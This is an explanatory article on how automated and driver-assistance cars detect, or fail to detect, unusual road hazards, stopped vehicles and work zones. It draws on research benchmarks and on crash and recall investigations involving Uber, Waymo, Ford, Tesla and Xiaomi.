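Small objects also return few points. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), which tested roadside lidars, a bicycle about 20 m (66 ft) away returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 m (131 ft). *RESOLVE* (2026), another roadside dataset, counts an object's label as valid only if at least five points fall on the object. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) applies the same minimum when scoring detectors. The half-metre box in the previous section returned only three points at 110 m (361 ft), so a detector that missed it at that distance would not be marked wrong under this rule.

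Newer lidars can help by measuring the speed of each point as well as its position. The sensors in *AevaScenes* still return 13 to 15 points per object at 200 to 400 m (656 to 1,312 ft). Adding the speed readings raised one detector's average precision for moving cars beyond 200 m from 33% to 67%. Four of the five researchers work for Aeva, which makes the lidar. The speed readings would not help detect a stationary mattress, because once the software subtracts the car's own motion, the mattress and the road beneath it both have a speed of zero.

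Vision-language models start from a much wider vocabulary because they train on images paired with text, so they may recognize a mattress even if no driving dataset contains one. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, adding knowledge from this kind of training to Mask2Anomaly raised its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5%. PixOOD, which uses no text, does much better on the same obstacles, so a wide vocabulary does not make up for a lack of fine detail. Mu and colleagues add that vision-language models have no explicit way to represent where things belong, which they need to distinguish a cone on the verge from a cone in the lane.

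### Adding a hazard to a real scene

These tests measure whether software notices an object, not whether the car would avoid it. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested avoidance by editing hazards into real street scenes. They started with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and defined 21 types of hazard, including blocked lanes, damaged road surfaces and pedestrians who emerge suddenly. A vision-language model picked suitable scenes and locations, and an image editor then inserted the hazards while changing as little else as possible. After automated checks, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. Human reviewers accepted 163 of the 168 pairs they inspected.

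Each planner received both versions of a scene, with the same navigation command and driving history. Any change in its path should therefore come from the edit. The human driver's recorded path was no longer a valid answer, since it might run straight through the new hazard, so the researchers marked out a hazard region and checked the planner's path against it. A path that touched the region counted as unsafe. Otherwise, it earned a clearance score of

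min(d / d_safe, 1),

where d is the smallest gap between the car and the hazard region, and d_safe is the required gap. Unsafe paths scored zero.

| Planner | Unsafe paths | Average clearance score |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% |

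ST-P3, a 2022 planner, did slightly better than the newer planners built on language models. When the hazard appeared, Impromptu VLA changed its path the most, by an average of 2.2 m (7 ft), but often in the wrong direction or by too little.

The unsafe rates are based on a single predicted path, so they are not crash rates. A moving car replans many times a second and may react as it gets closer. The scenes are also urban, the hazards are artificial, and all seven planners are research systems. Nor can we tell from a failed path whether the planner missed the hazard or detected it and responded badly. The results do show that good scores on routine driving are weak evidence that a planner can handle unusual hazards.

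Luo and colleagues also asked a small vision-language model to choose among five responses, such as slowing down or stopping. It chose an acceptable one in 52% of cases and was not cautious enough in 46%. When a second model first described the hazard and recommended a response, the figures improved to 71% and 29%. Larger models may do better, but they usually take longer to answer.

### Tempe, March 18, 2018

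The first time an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian, its system detected her but never classified her consistently. Uber was testing a modified Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, with a supervising operator at the wheel. At about 10 p.m., the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded:

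| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
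| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane; the SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; too late to steer around; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and treated the object as stationary, even though it had recorded several seconds of positions that would have shown steady movement across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. "Other" was in effect a class for unknown objects, but it did little good because the software assumed that these objects would stay where they were and disregarded them unless they were directly in the SUV's path.

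The SUV had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 m (243 ft) from the point of collision. A car at 45 mph (72 km/h) needs about 44 m (144 ft) to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such cases because it worried about false alarms. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her to do so. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe.

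The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died. If the system had started an emergency stop 1.2 seconds before impact and braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay, the SUV would have hit her at about 31 mph (50 km/h). Based on the injury curves in the previous section, that would have lowered her risk of death from about 30% to 10%.

The classification errors were only part of the failure. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

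Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the woman at 88 m (289 ft) and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

### Waymo's chains and gates

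Waymo's driverless vehicles had trouble with more ordinary objects. The company recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. Nobody was hurt in the collisions. NHTSA had cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024.

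Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but did not say how many had each cause. A chain is hard to detect even at close range. With the lidar spacing used in the previous section, rows of points are 5.6 cm (2.2 in) apart at 16 m, so much of a chain 2 cm (0.8 in) thick can hang between them. The chain also leaves most of the space behind it visible, which makes the way ahead look clear.

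The filing gives no speeds, but chains and gates usually close off driveways and car parks, where vehicles move slowly. A car at 10 mph (16 km/h) has about 1/42 of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph (105 km/h), so the same mistake is far less likely to injure anyone. Slow collisions also gave Waymo time to collect examples and correct the software. It updated the whole fleet between November 7 and December 26, 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall on May 12, 2025.

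## Stopped vehicles, and the choice between missed hazards and false braking

Stopped cars are common on the road and in the data that detectors train on. Driver-assistance systems still hit them at highway speed, partly because engineers program the software to ignore many of the signals that a stopped car produces. Bridges, signs and barriers produce similar signals, and braking for all of them would also be dangerous.

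### How a stopped car appears to radar

Many Level 2 cars watch the road ahead with radar and a camera. The radar measures speed from the shift in an echo's frequency, known as the Doppler effect. For a closing speed v and a transmitted frequency f, the shift is

Δf = 2vf/c,

where c is the speed of light. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a typical 77 GHz car radar measures a shift of about 16 kHz from anything standing still ahead. A car ahead doing 60 mph (97 km/h) causes a shift of only 2.3 kHz, so it stands out. For a stopped car, the software has only distance, direction and the strength of the echo to tell it from a guardrail or a bridge.

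Radar measures direction coarsely, and it is least precise vertically because traditional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row. Suppose the radar sits 0.5 m (20 in) above the road and an overpass crosses at 5 m (16 ft). From 110 m (361 ft), the distance a car needs to stop from 75 mph (121 km/h), the underside of the bridge is only 2.3 degrees above the radar. If the car's nose dips by one degree, everything at that distance appears 1.9 m (6 ft) higher. At 16 m (52 ft), the angle is 16 degrees and the bridge is easy to rule out as an obstacle, but a car at highway speed can no longer stop in that distance.

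Bends add a sideways error. The curve in Philadelphia had a radius of 5,729 ft (1,746 m) before roadworks tightened it, according to the NTSB. Even on a bend that gentle, the lane curves 3.5 m (11 ft) to the side, almost its full width, over 110 m. A sign on the outside of the bend can therefore be straight ahead of the radar, while a car stopped in the lane is off to one side.

Other sensors can resolve some of this confusion. With the lidar spacing used earlier, about 12 rows of points fit between the radar's height and the bridge at 110 m. A camera can recognize a car by its shape, but the software has to infer the car's movement from how fast its image grows. In the camera described earlier, a car 110 m away is about 60 pixels wide. If the approaching vehicle is doing 75 mph, the image of a stopped car grows by about 2 pixels in a tenth of a second, while the image of a car doing 65 mph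 (105 km/h) grows by a quarter of a pixel. The software needs several frames to measure this growth reliably, and at night it may have little more than two tail lights to measure.

### Where to set the threshold

Even a small error rate causes many false alarms, because harmless objects vastly outnumber real obstacles. Suppose a car meets one real obstacle in its lane every 10,000 miles (16,000 km) and passes two harmless roadside objects per mile. That makes 20,000 harmless objects for every real obstacle. If the software mistakes 0.1% of them for hazards, the car brakes falsely 20 times per real obstacle. Even if the car also brakes for every real obstacle, only one in 21 braking events is justified. Someone who drives 12,000 miles (19,000 km) a year would experience false braking about once every two weeks.

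Whether that is too often depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, C_m the harm of failing to brake for a real one, and C_f the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p · C_m > (1 − p) · C_f, or p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a missed obstacle does 100 times as much harm as a false braking, the car should brake whenever the probability p that the obstacle is real is above about 1%. Even a system that is right only once in every 21 times it brakes would then be worth having. But drivers feel every false braking and may switch the system off. Drivers of the Ford Mach-E can switch off automatic emergency braking until the next start and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB wants Ford to prevent this in new vehicles.

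Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. If radar and camera each misclassify 1% of harmless objects as hazards, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same object only 0.01% of the time. That cuts false brakings to 2 per real obstacle. But it also increases missed detections, because if each sensor detects 90% of real obstacles, only 81% are detected by both. Ford's emergency braking depends on combined radar and camera data in this way. Its collision warning can act on radar alone, but only when the object is moving.

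### Why speed makes the choice harder

At highway speed, the car has to decide whether to brake while the object is still far away and the evidence is weak. In a standard model of this problem from signal detection theory, the software gives every object a score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless objects and a higher number, d′, for real obstacles. A larger d′ means that the evidence separates the two groups better. The table assumes that d′ is 5 for nearby objects and 3 for objects at highway stopping distance.

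| False-alarm rate | False brakings per real obstacle | Real obstacles detected nearby | Real obstacles detected far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 97% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 90% | 24% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 77% | 10% |

If the software were set to detect 90% of real obstacles at the longer distance, its false-alarm rate would be 4.3%, and the car would brake unnecessarily about every 12 miles (19 km). Both values of d′ are invented, so the example illustrates only the pattern.

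Waiting for better evidence helps, but a fast car has less time to wait. The Philadelphia log lists a vehicle only if it is within 150 m (492 ft). If the software can't judge objects much farther away than that, a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) has 5.3 seconds after a stopped vehicle comes into range before it is too late to stop. At 75 mph it has 1.2 seconds. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, normally brakes gently, which leaves even less time. At 3 m/s², a stop from 75 mph takes 204 m (670 ft), which is longer than the 150 m range.

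A false stop also does more harm on a freeway, where the driver behind may not be able to stop in time, and so does hitting a real obstacle. The danger of a false stop therefore does not by itself justify ignoring stopped cars. The stronger argument for a strict threshold is that evidence about distant objects is poor, so a looser threshold would cause many false stops.

### Ford's rule for stationary objects

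Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at high speed. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the summary that opened the second stage of the agency's investigation, puts the cutoff at 62 mph (100 km/h) and attributes the restriction to the risk of false detections at long distances. The NTSB puts the cutoff at 65 mph. Both fatal crashes happened at well over 70 mph, above either figure.

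This rule counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. It therefore applies to a car that stopped before coming into range, but not to one that brakes to a halt in a queue while the system is tracking it. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. It described its balance between missed hazards and false braking as consistent with the rest of the industry.

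Automatic emergency braking stays on at all speeds for vehicles ahead, but Ford did not expect it to make up for the cutoff. Ford representatives told investigators that current radar and camera systems would not detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake when the car is moving fast, the road is dark and nearby vehicles are changing lanes. That left the driver to brake in those conditions. BlueCruise allows hands-free highway driving at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), so the cutoff applies to much of the driving Ford sells it for.

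A map could make a looser rule practical. The Mach-E's stored map includes large structures such as overpasses, and braking software can in principle use such a map to discount an echo where a bridge stands. But the software would then risk also discounting a car stopped under the bridge.

Drivers had little chance of learning about the cutoff. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*, a report on the NTSB's hearing, says the board's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that carmakers disclose poor detection of stationary objects only in owner's manuals, which many people never read in full. Ford's manual warns that adaptive cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but the NTSB found no specific statement in it that the system will not slow for stationary vehicles at high speed.

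### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The NTSB calculated that the Honda had been in view for 1,300 ft (396 m), or about 12 seconds. That is more than three times the distance a car needs to stop from that speed. Another driver had already swerved around the Honda at least five seconds earlier.

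Neither the Ford nor its driver, who was looking mostly at the navigation screen, braked or steered away. Emergency braking was switched on, but the system never requested it. The module that should have stored the object detections recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors had missed the Honda or the software had ignored a detection. The remedy depends on which happened, because better sensors would help with a missed detection but the software would need a different rule if it had ignored one.

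The Philadelphia crash came eight days later. On an empty road, the stopped Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 ft (160 m), but a car that swerved out of the Ford's lane shortened the view. The Ford would cover 524 ft in 5 seconds at the speed it was traveling, compared with 7.9 seconds at the work zone's 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. Ford's cutoff would not have applied at that speed, so adaptive cruise control could also have braked.

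The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the main cause of each crash. In San Antonio, it listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limit feature, which lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph (32 km/h) above the posted limit. It also judged that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle either situation.

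Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the equipment can work as Ford designed it and still leave the driver to respond to stopped vehicles.

NHTSA is investigating whether such a design is a safety defect. Its 2025 summary covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. The agency also searched records for other Ford and Lincoln models with Level 2 systems, about 2.5 million vehicles in all, and found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. In six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Four of the six cars were Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and the other two had Ford's hands-on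 system. Many drivers who had not crashed reported that the car failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they had to brake hard.

These figures don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA did not yet know how many miles the cars had driven with the system on. It asked for that mileage in a June 2025 letter to Ford, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*. NHTSA also asked Ford to justify its speed thresholds, list the alternatives it considered, and assess the effect of tail lights, hazard lights, darkness and road gradient. The investigation was still open when the NTSB reported in March 2026, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

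The NTSB also recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for carmakers to set a maximum speed for these systems based on what the systems can do. A lower maximum would make the threshold easier to choose, because a slower car can wait for better evidence and still stop. The board noted that a recent federal safety standard covers crashes like these two, in which a fast car hits a stationary vehicle in the dark. So regulators evidently expect newer systems to do better than Ford said its own could.

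### Tesla and both kinds of error

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance systems both for braking unnecessarily and for failing to brake. In February 2022, it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 owners complained over nine months that their cars had braked suddenly for no apparent reason. At the time, it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. Many of the cars had no radar, which suggests that camera-based systems also raise false alarms. A few months before that investigation, Tesla had recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

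Complaints probably overrepresent false braking relative to missed hazards. A driver notices every phantom braking, but learns that the system has missed a stopped car only by waiting dangerously long to brake. If engineers adjust the threshold mainly in response to complaints, they will tend to set it too high.

NHTSA opened its investigation into failures to brake in August 2021. According to Digital Trends, it covered about 765,000 Teslas with Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, and began with 11 crashes at emergency scenes. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and closed it in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or reduce the impact. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten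 seconds in 19 of those.

In five seconds at 65 mph, a car travels 145 m (477 ft), well over the 85 m (279 ft) it needs to stop on a dry road. Some of these hazards were therefore visible early enough for the car to stop. Those crashes are much stronger evidence of a detection or threshold problem than crashes in which something appears at the last moment. They don't show how often Autopilot fails, because NHTSA reviewed crashes, not the times the system braked correctly.

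In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that dealt mainly with the driver. It made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering feature easier to switch on and off, added checks on the driver, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. None of these changes makes the car better at recognizing a stopped vehicle. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, and Digital Trends notes that the agency's preliminary analysis had found crashes in cars that already had the update.

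### Fairfield, October 13, 2026

Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of eastbound Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were there because of a fatal crash about an hour earlier. They had closed four lanes with cones and flares, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026). Two officers in the car were seriously injured. Two others standing behind it ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The hospital released the injured officers the next day.

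The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told officers that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. In Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?*, the CHP stresses that Full Self-Driving is only a Level 2 system. Investigators had not independently confirmed that it was active at impact, according to Digital Trends, and the CHP had not released the car's model or software version.

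If the driver is right, the system failed both to avoid a stopped vehicle and to wake him or stop the car when he fell asleep. Suppressed radar echoes would be an unlikely explanation, since Tesla's current system relies on cameras alone. The camera software might have failed to detect the patrol car, or detected it without enough confidence to brake. If Full Self-Driving was off, the crash is not evidence of how it handles stopped vehicles, though it would be unclear why the car's emergency braking did not prevent the collision. The car's data logs could show which system was active. Infobae reported that, as of October 20, police had not disclosed what technical data they had collected or whether the car had recorded any warnings before the impact.

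## Roadworks, emergency scenes and flooded roads

The officers in Fairfield had put out cones and flares to close the lanes. A system that understood these markers would have left those lanes before reaching the patrol car. Cones are fairly easy to detect one by one, but a perception system can detect every object in such a scene and still misread it. Roadworks and emergencies change which parts of the road a vehicle may use and whose instructions it should follow, and working out those changes from the objects together is harder than detecting each one.

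### When the map is wrong

A stored map shows the lanes as they were when someone surveyed them. Road crews can shift, narrow or close a lane overnight, and software that combines the map with sensor data then has to choose which to use where the two conflict.

Suppose roadworks close a particular lane on one trip in 1,000, and the camera picks up a cone-like shape that is 100 times as likely to appear when the lane is closed as when it is open. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lane is closed is

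(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) ≈ 9%.

The software would still treat the lane as probably open. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 91%. But two shapes in the same image are not independent, because one patch of glare can distort both.

Old and new lane markings can conflict at roadworks. Crews grind off the old lines and paint new ones, but grinding leaves a scar that can shine like paint on a wet road, so a lane detector may find both sets. The rules for choosing between them vary by country. In Germany, temporary lines are yellow and override the white ones, while in the United States a yellow line separates opposing traffic.

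People directing traffic can override road markings, signs and traffic lights. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, and a worker with a paddle may hold them at a green one. The software has to recognize the gesture and determine whether the person is directing traffic and whether the gesture is meant for this vehicle. A worker beckoning to a colleague makes much the same movement as one waving a car on.

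### How a row of cones closes a lane

Work zones usually close a lane with a slanting row of cones called a taper. The US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets its minimum length at speeds of 45 mph (72 km/h) and above as

L = W × S,

where L is the length in feet, W the width of the closed lane in feet and S the speed of traffic in mph. A 12 ft (3.7 m) lane at 65 mph (105 km/h) needs a taper 780 ft (238 m) long, with cones up to 65 ft (20 m) apart. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a different formula gives 125 ft (38 m), with cones up to 25 ft (8 m) apart.

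The longer taper gives drivers more time to merge, but its pattern is harder for software to detect. Each cone stands only 1 ft (0.3 m) further across the lane than the one before, so the first two or three form a line that looks almost parallel to the lane. When a car reaches the first cone, the last is 238 m away. At that distance, a cone 0.7 m (28 in) tall spans about 11 pixels in the image from the camera described earlier.

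Beyond the taper, the cones along the closed lane may stand 130 ft (40 m) apart. A planner that only avoids objects has plenty of room to drive between the cones. It has to treat the row as a line it must not cross, even if a passing truck has knocked over some of the cones.

### Testing planners on real work zones

Researchers built the ROADWork dataset from dashcam videos of American work zones, because ordinary driving datasets contain few such scenes. In the first tests on it, general-purpose image models did badly, and training detectors on the new images raised their average precision by about 32 points. Much of the difficulty in recognizing cones, barriers and temporary signs therefore comes from a lack of training examples.

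Ghosh and colleagues then used the videos to test planning. A single moving camera shows the shape of a scene but not its true size, so they matched the footage to Google Street View images with known positions. They recovered 4,244 scenes in 17 cities from 4,375 videos, with the three-dimensional positions of vehicles, cones and other objects, and called the collection ROADWork4D. On a separate dataset where they could check accuracy, the median error in the car's path was within 10 cm (4 in), though a whole scene could still be 3 to 9 m (10 to 30 ft) out of place on the map.

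The planners' low scores described earlier, on the 2,201 scenes used for driving tests, came from a strict version of the test. It allowed a planner to use only the lane segments the human driver had followed, which roughly match the channel left open by the cones. A looser version allowed any mapped lane on the route.

| Planner | Score, open channel only | Score, any mapped lane | Left the allowed area, open channel only | Left the allowed area, any mapped lane |
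|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto with added rules | 57.5 | 68.8 | 17.8% | 1.2% |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 53.0 | 57.4 | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 23.4% | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 30.9 | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.0% | 5.3% |

The best planner almost always stayed in a mapped lane, but in more than one scene in six it left the part of the road that was open to traffic. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this happens because it follows lane centrelines from the map, which helps in normal driving but misleads it when cones direct traffic elsewhere.

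Removing every moving vehicle and pedestrian raised the best score only from 57.5 to 62.2, so other traffic was not the main difficulty. More varied training helped PlanTF, the weakest planner, but after training on work zones from all 17 cities it only matched Diffusion Planner, which had trained on none of these work zones.

These tests provide little evidence about driving at highway speeds. The full collection covers 724.5 km (450 miles) in 35.2 hours, an average of about 21 km/h (13 mph), in daylight and good weather. The simulation leaves out workers directing traffic. It may also be too easy because the researchers kept only scenes in which the human driver's path scored well against an ordinary map. If cones had led traffic off the mapped road, that path could score badly, and they would have excluded the scene.

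### Waymo's closed freeways

Waymo's driverless cars made similar mistakes on real freeways in the spring of 2026. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It recalled the software on all 3,871 vehicles it had equipped for driverless freeway travel.

The first six cases were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo began reviewing the cases on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

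Those measures did not prevent seven cars from entering freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. This time the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane next to their own. Better information about closed ramps might not have helped, because a car already on the freeway has to recognize the edge of the work zone as it drives alongside.

Passenger Elliot Slade was probably describing one of the seven when he posted that his Waymo had "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it (SFist, 2026). The recall report doesn't include the cars' speeds or details of individual trips, so it doesn't confirm his account of the speed.

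Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is a planning error and can arise even when the software has detected every cone. Suppose a truck brakes ahead, and the planner estimates the risk of a collision at 1 in 1,000 if the car stays in its lane and 1 in 10,000 if it moves into the closed lane. The closed lane is likely to get the lower estimate because it has no traffic in it. Unless the planner adds a large enough penalty for crossing the cones, it will choose the closed lane, where people are working.

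Shared software also explains how so many cars could make the same mistake on one day. If one robotaxi misreads a closure, every other car in the fleet that reaches it may do the same until the company intervenes, whereas a human driver's error doesn't spread to other drivers.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8 and began updating the cars on June 16. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Apart from the software in the cars, Waymo improved its identification of planned roadworks and allowed more use of remote assistance, so that a person elsewhere can advise a car that has entered a construction zone.

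Slowing down on weak evidence is probably the most useful of these changes at highway speed. A 9% chance that a lane is closed may not justify a sudden lane change, but it can justify easing off the accelerator. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph (105 to 72 km/h) roughly halves the distance a car needs to stop and gives the sensors more time to detect the next cones.

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and every driverless car in its fleet had the update by June 29. On July 30, the company announced that passengers could take freeway trips again, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

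### The second recall

The return lasted less than four months before California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department said three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions. It said another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was running a traffic break, in which an officer drives ahead of traffic to slow or hold it. A traffic break closes the road without cones, and the closure moves with the patrol car.

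Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On November 19, it filed another recall because, in "unusual circumstances," a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It was still working on a remedy, and its cars continued to operate on city streets.

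The news reports don't date the Burlingame incidents, so some may have happened before the June update. But Waymo probably wouldn't have needed another recall and a nationwide halt if the update had solved the problem. Its April measures had also proved inadequate within weeks. Each fix may have worked on the cases that prompted it, but closures vary so much that success on known layouts is weak evidence that the cars will handle a new one.

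### Anhui, March 29, 2025

Under Level 2 assistance, the driver is supposed to catch the system's errors at roadworks. One night, a Xiaomi SU7 was on an expressway in China's Anhui province with its Level 2 navigation assistant on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The driver had a few seconds to react before the car hit a concrete barrier. Three people died.

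Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later:

| Time | What Xiaomi reported |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistant is on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns the driver about distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
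| 22:44:26 | The driver presses the pedal 38% of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before impact was about 97 km/h (60 mph). At that speed the car still had 70% of the kinetic energy it had at 116 km/h.

The warning came roughly two to four seconds before the crash, during which the car covered about 60 to 120 m (197 to 394 ft) at the speeds in the timeline. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to apply the brakes needs about 135 m (443 ft) to stop from 116 km/h on a dry road, even with firm braking. This driver began to respond within about a second and still had too little room to stop. Harder braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the driver also had to work out where the road now went.

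The timeline does not show when the sensors first picked up the barriers or any signs before them, so it is unclear whether the software detected the closure late or detected it earlier and misjudged it. The car was the standard version of the SU7, which has no lidar. Xiaomi also said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. An emergency system built to recognize cars and people gives little protection against such obstacles.

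The Chinese government first responded on April 16, 2025, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to test driver-assistance features fully, state their limits clearly and stop exaggerating them in advertising. In September, the ministry published draft compulsory safety requirements for Level 2 systems. That same month, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s because their highway assistant might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle extreme situations. Xiaomi's remedy was a software update.

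### Emergency scenes and NHTSA's letter

Emergency crews close roads without notice, so an advance list of roadworks can't include these closures. In its July 8, 2026, letter to driverless vehicle developers, NHTSA reported "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

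The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situations it encounters. A developer therefore can't answer this criticism by showing that no part malfunctioned. The letter doesn't include the number of incidents or any company names, so it does not show how common such failures are or whose cars are worst.

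After a fatal shooting at a bar in Austin, a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance until a police officer drove the robotaxi out of the way, according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. San Francisco fire officials have complained of cars that froze and trapped emergency vehicles in their stations. Crews have few people to spare for dealing with these cars because they don't bring extra staff to an emergency, as NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out in TTNews (2026).

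A car that stops because it can't interpret flashing lights may block an ambulance, even though stopping is usually the safe response to confusion on a slow street. To move aside, the car has to work out the ambulance's route and perhaps break an ordinary traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line.

NHTSA told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target and noted that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment to Axios.

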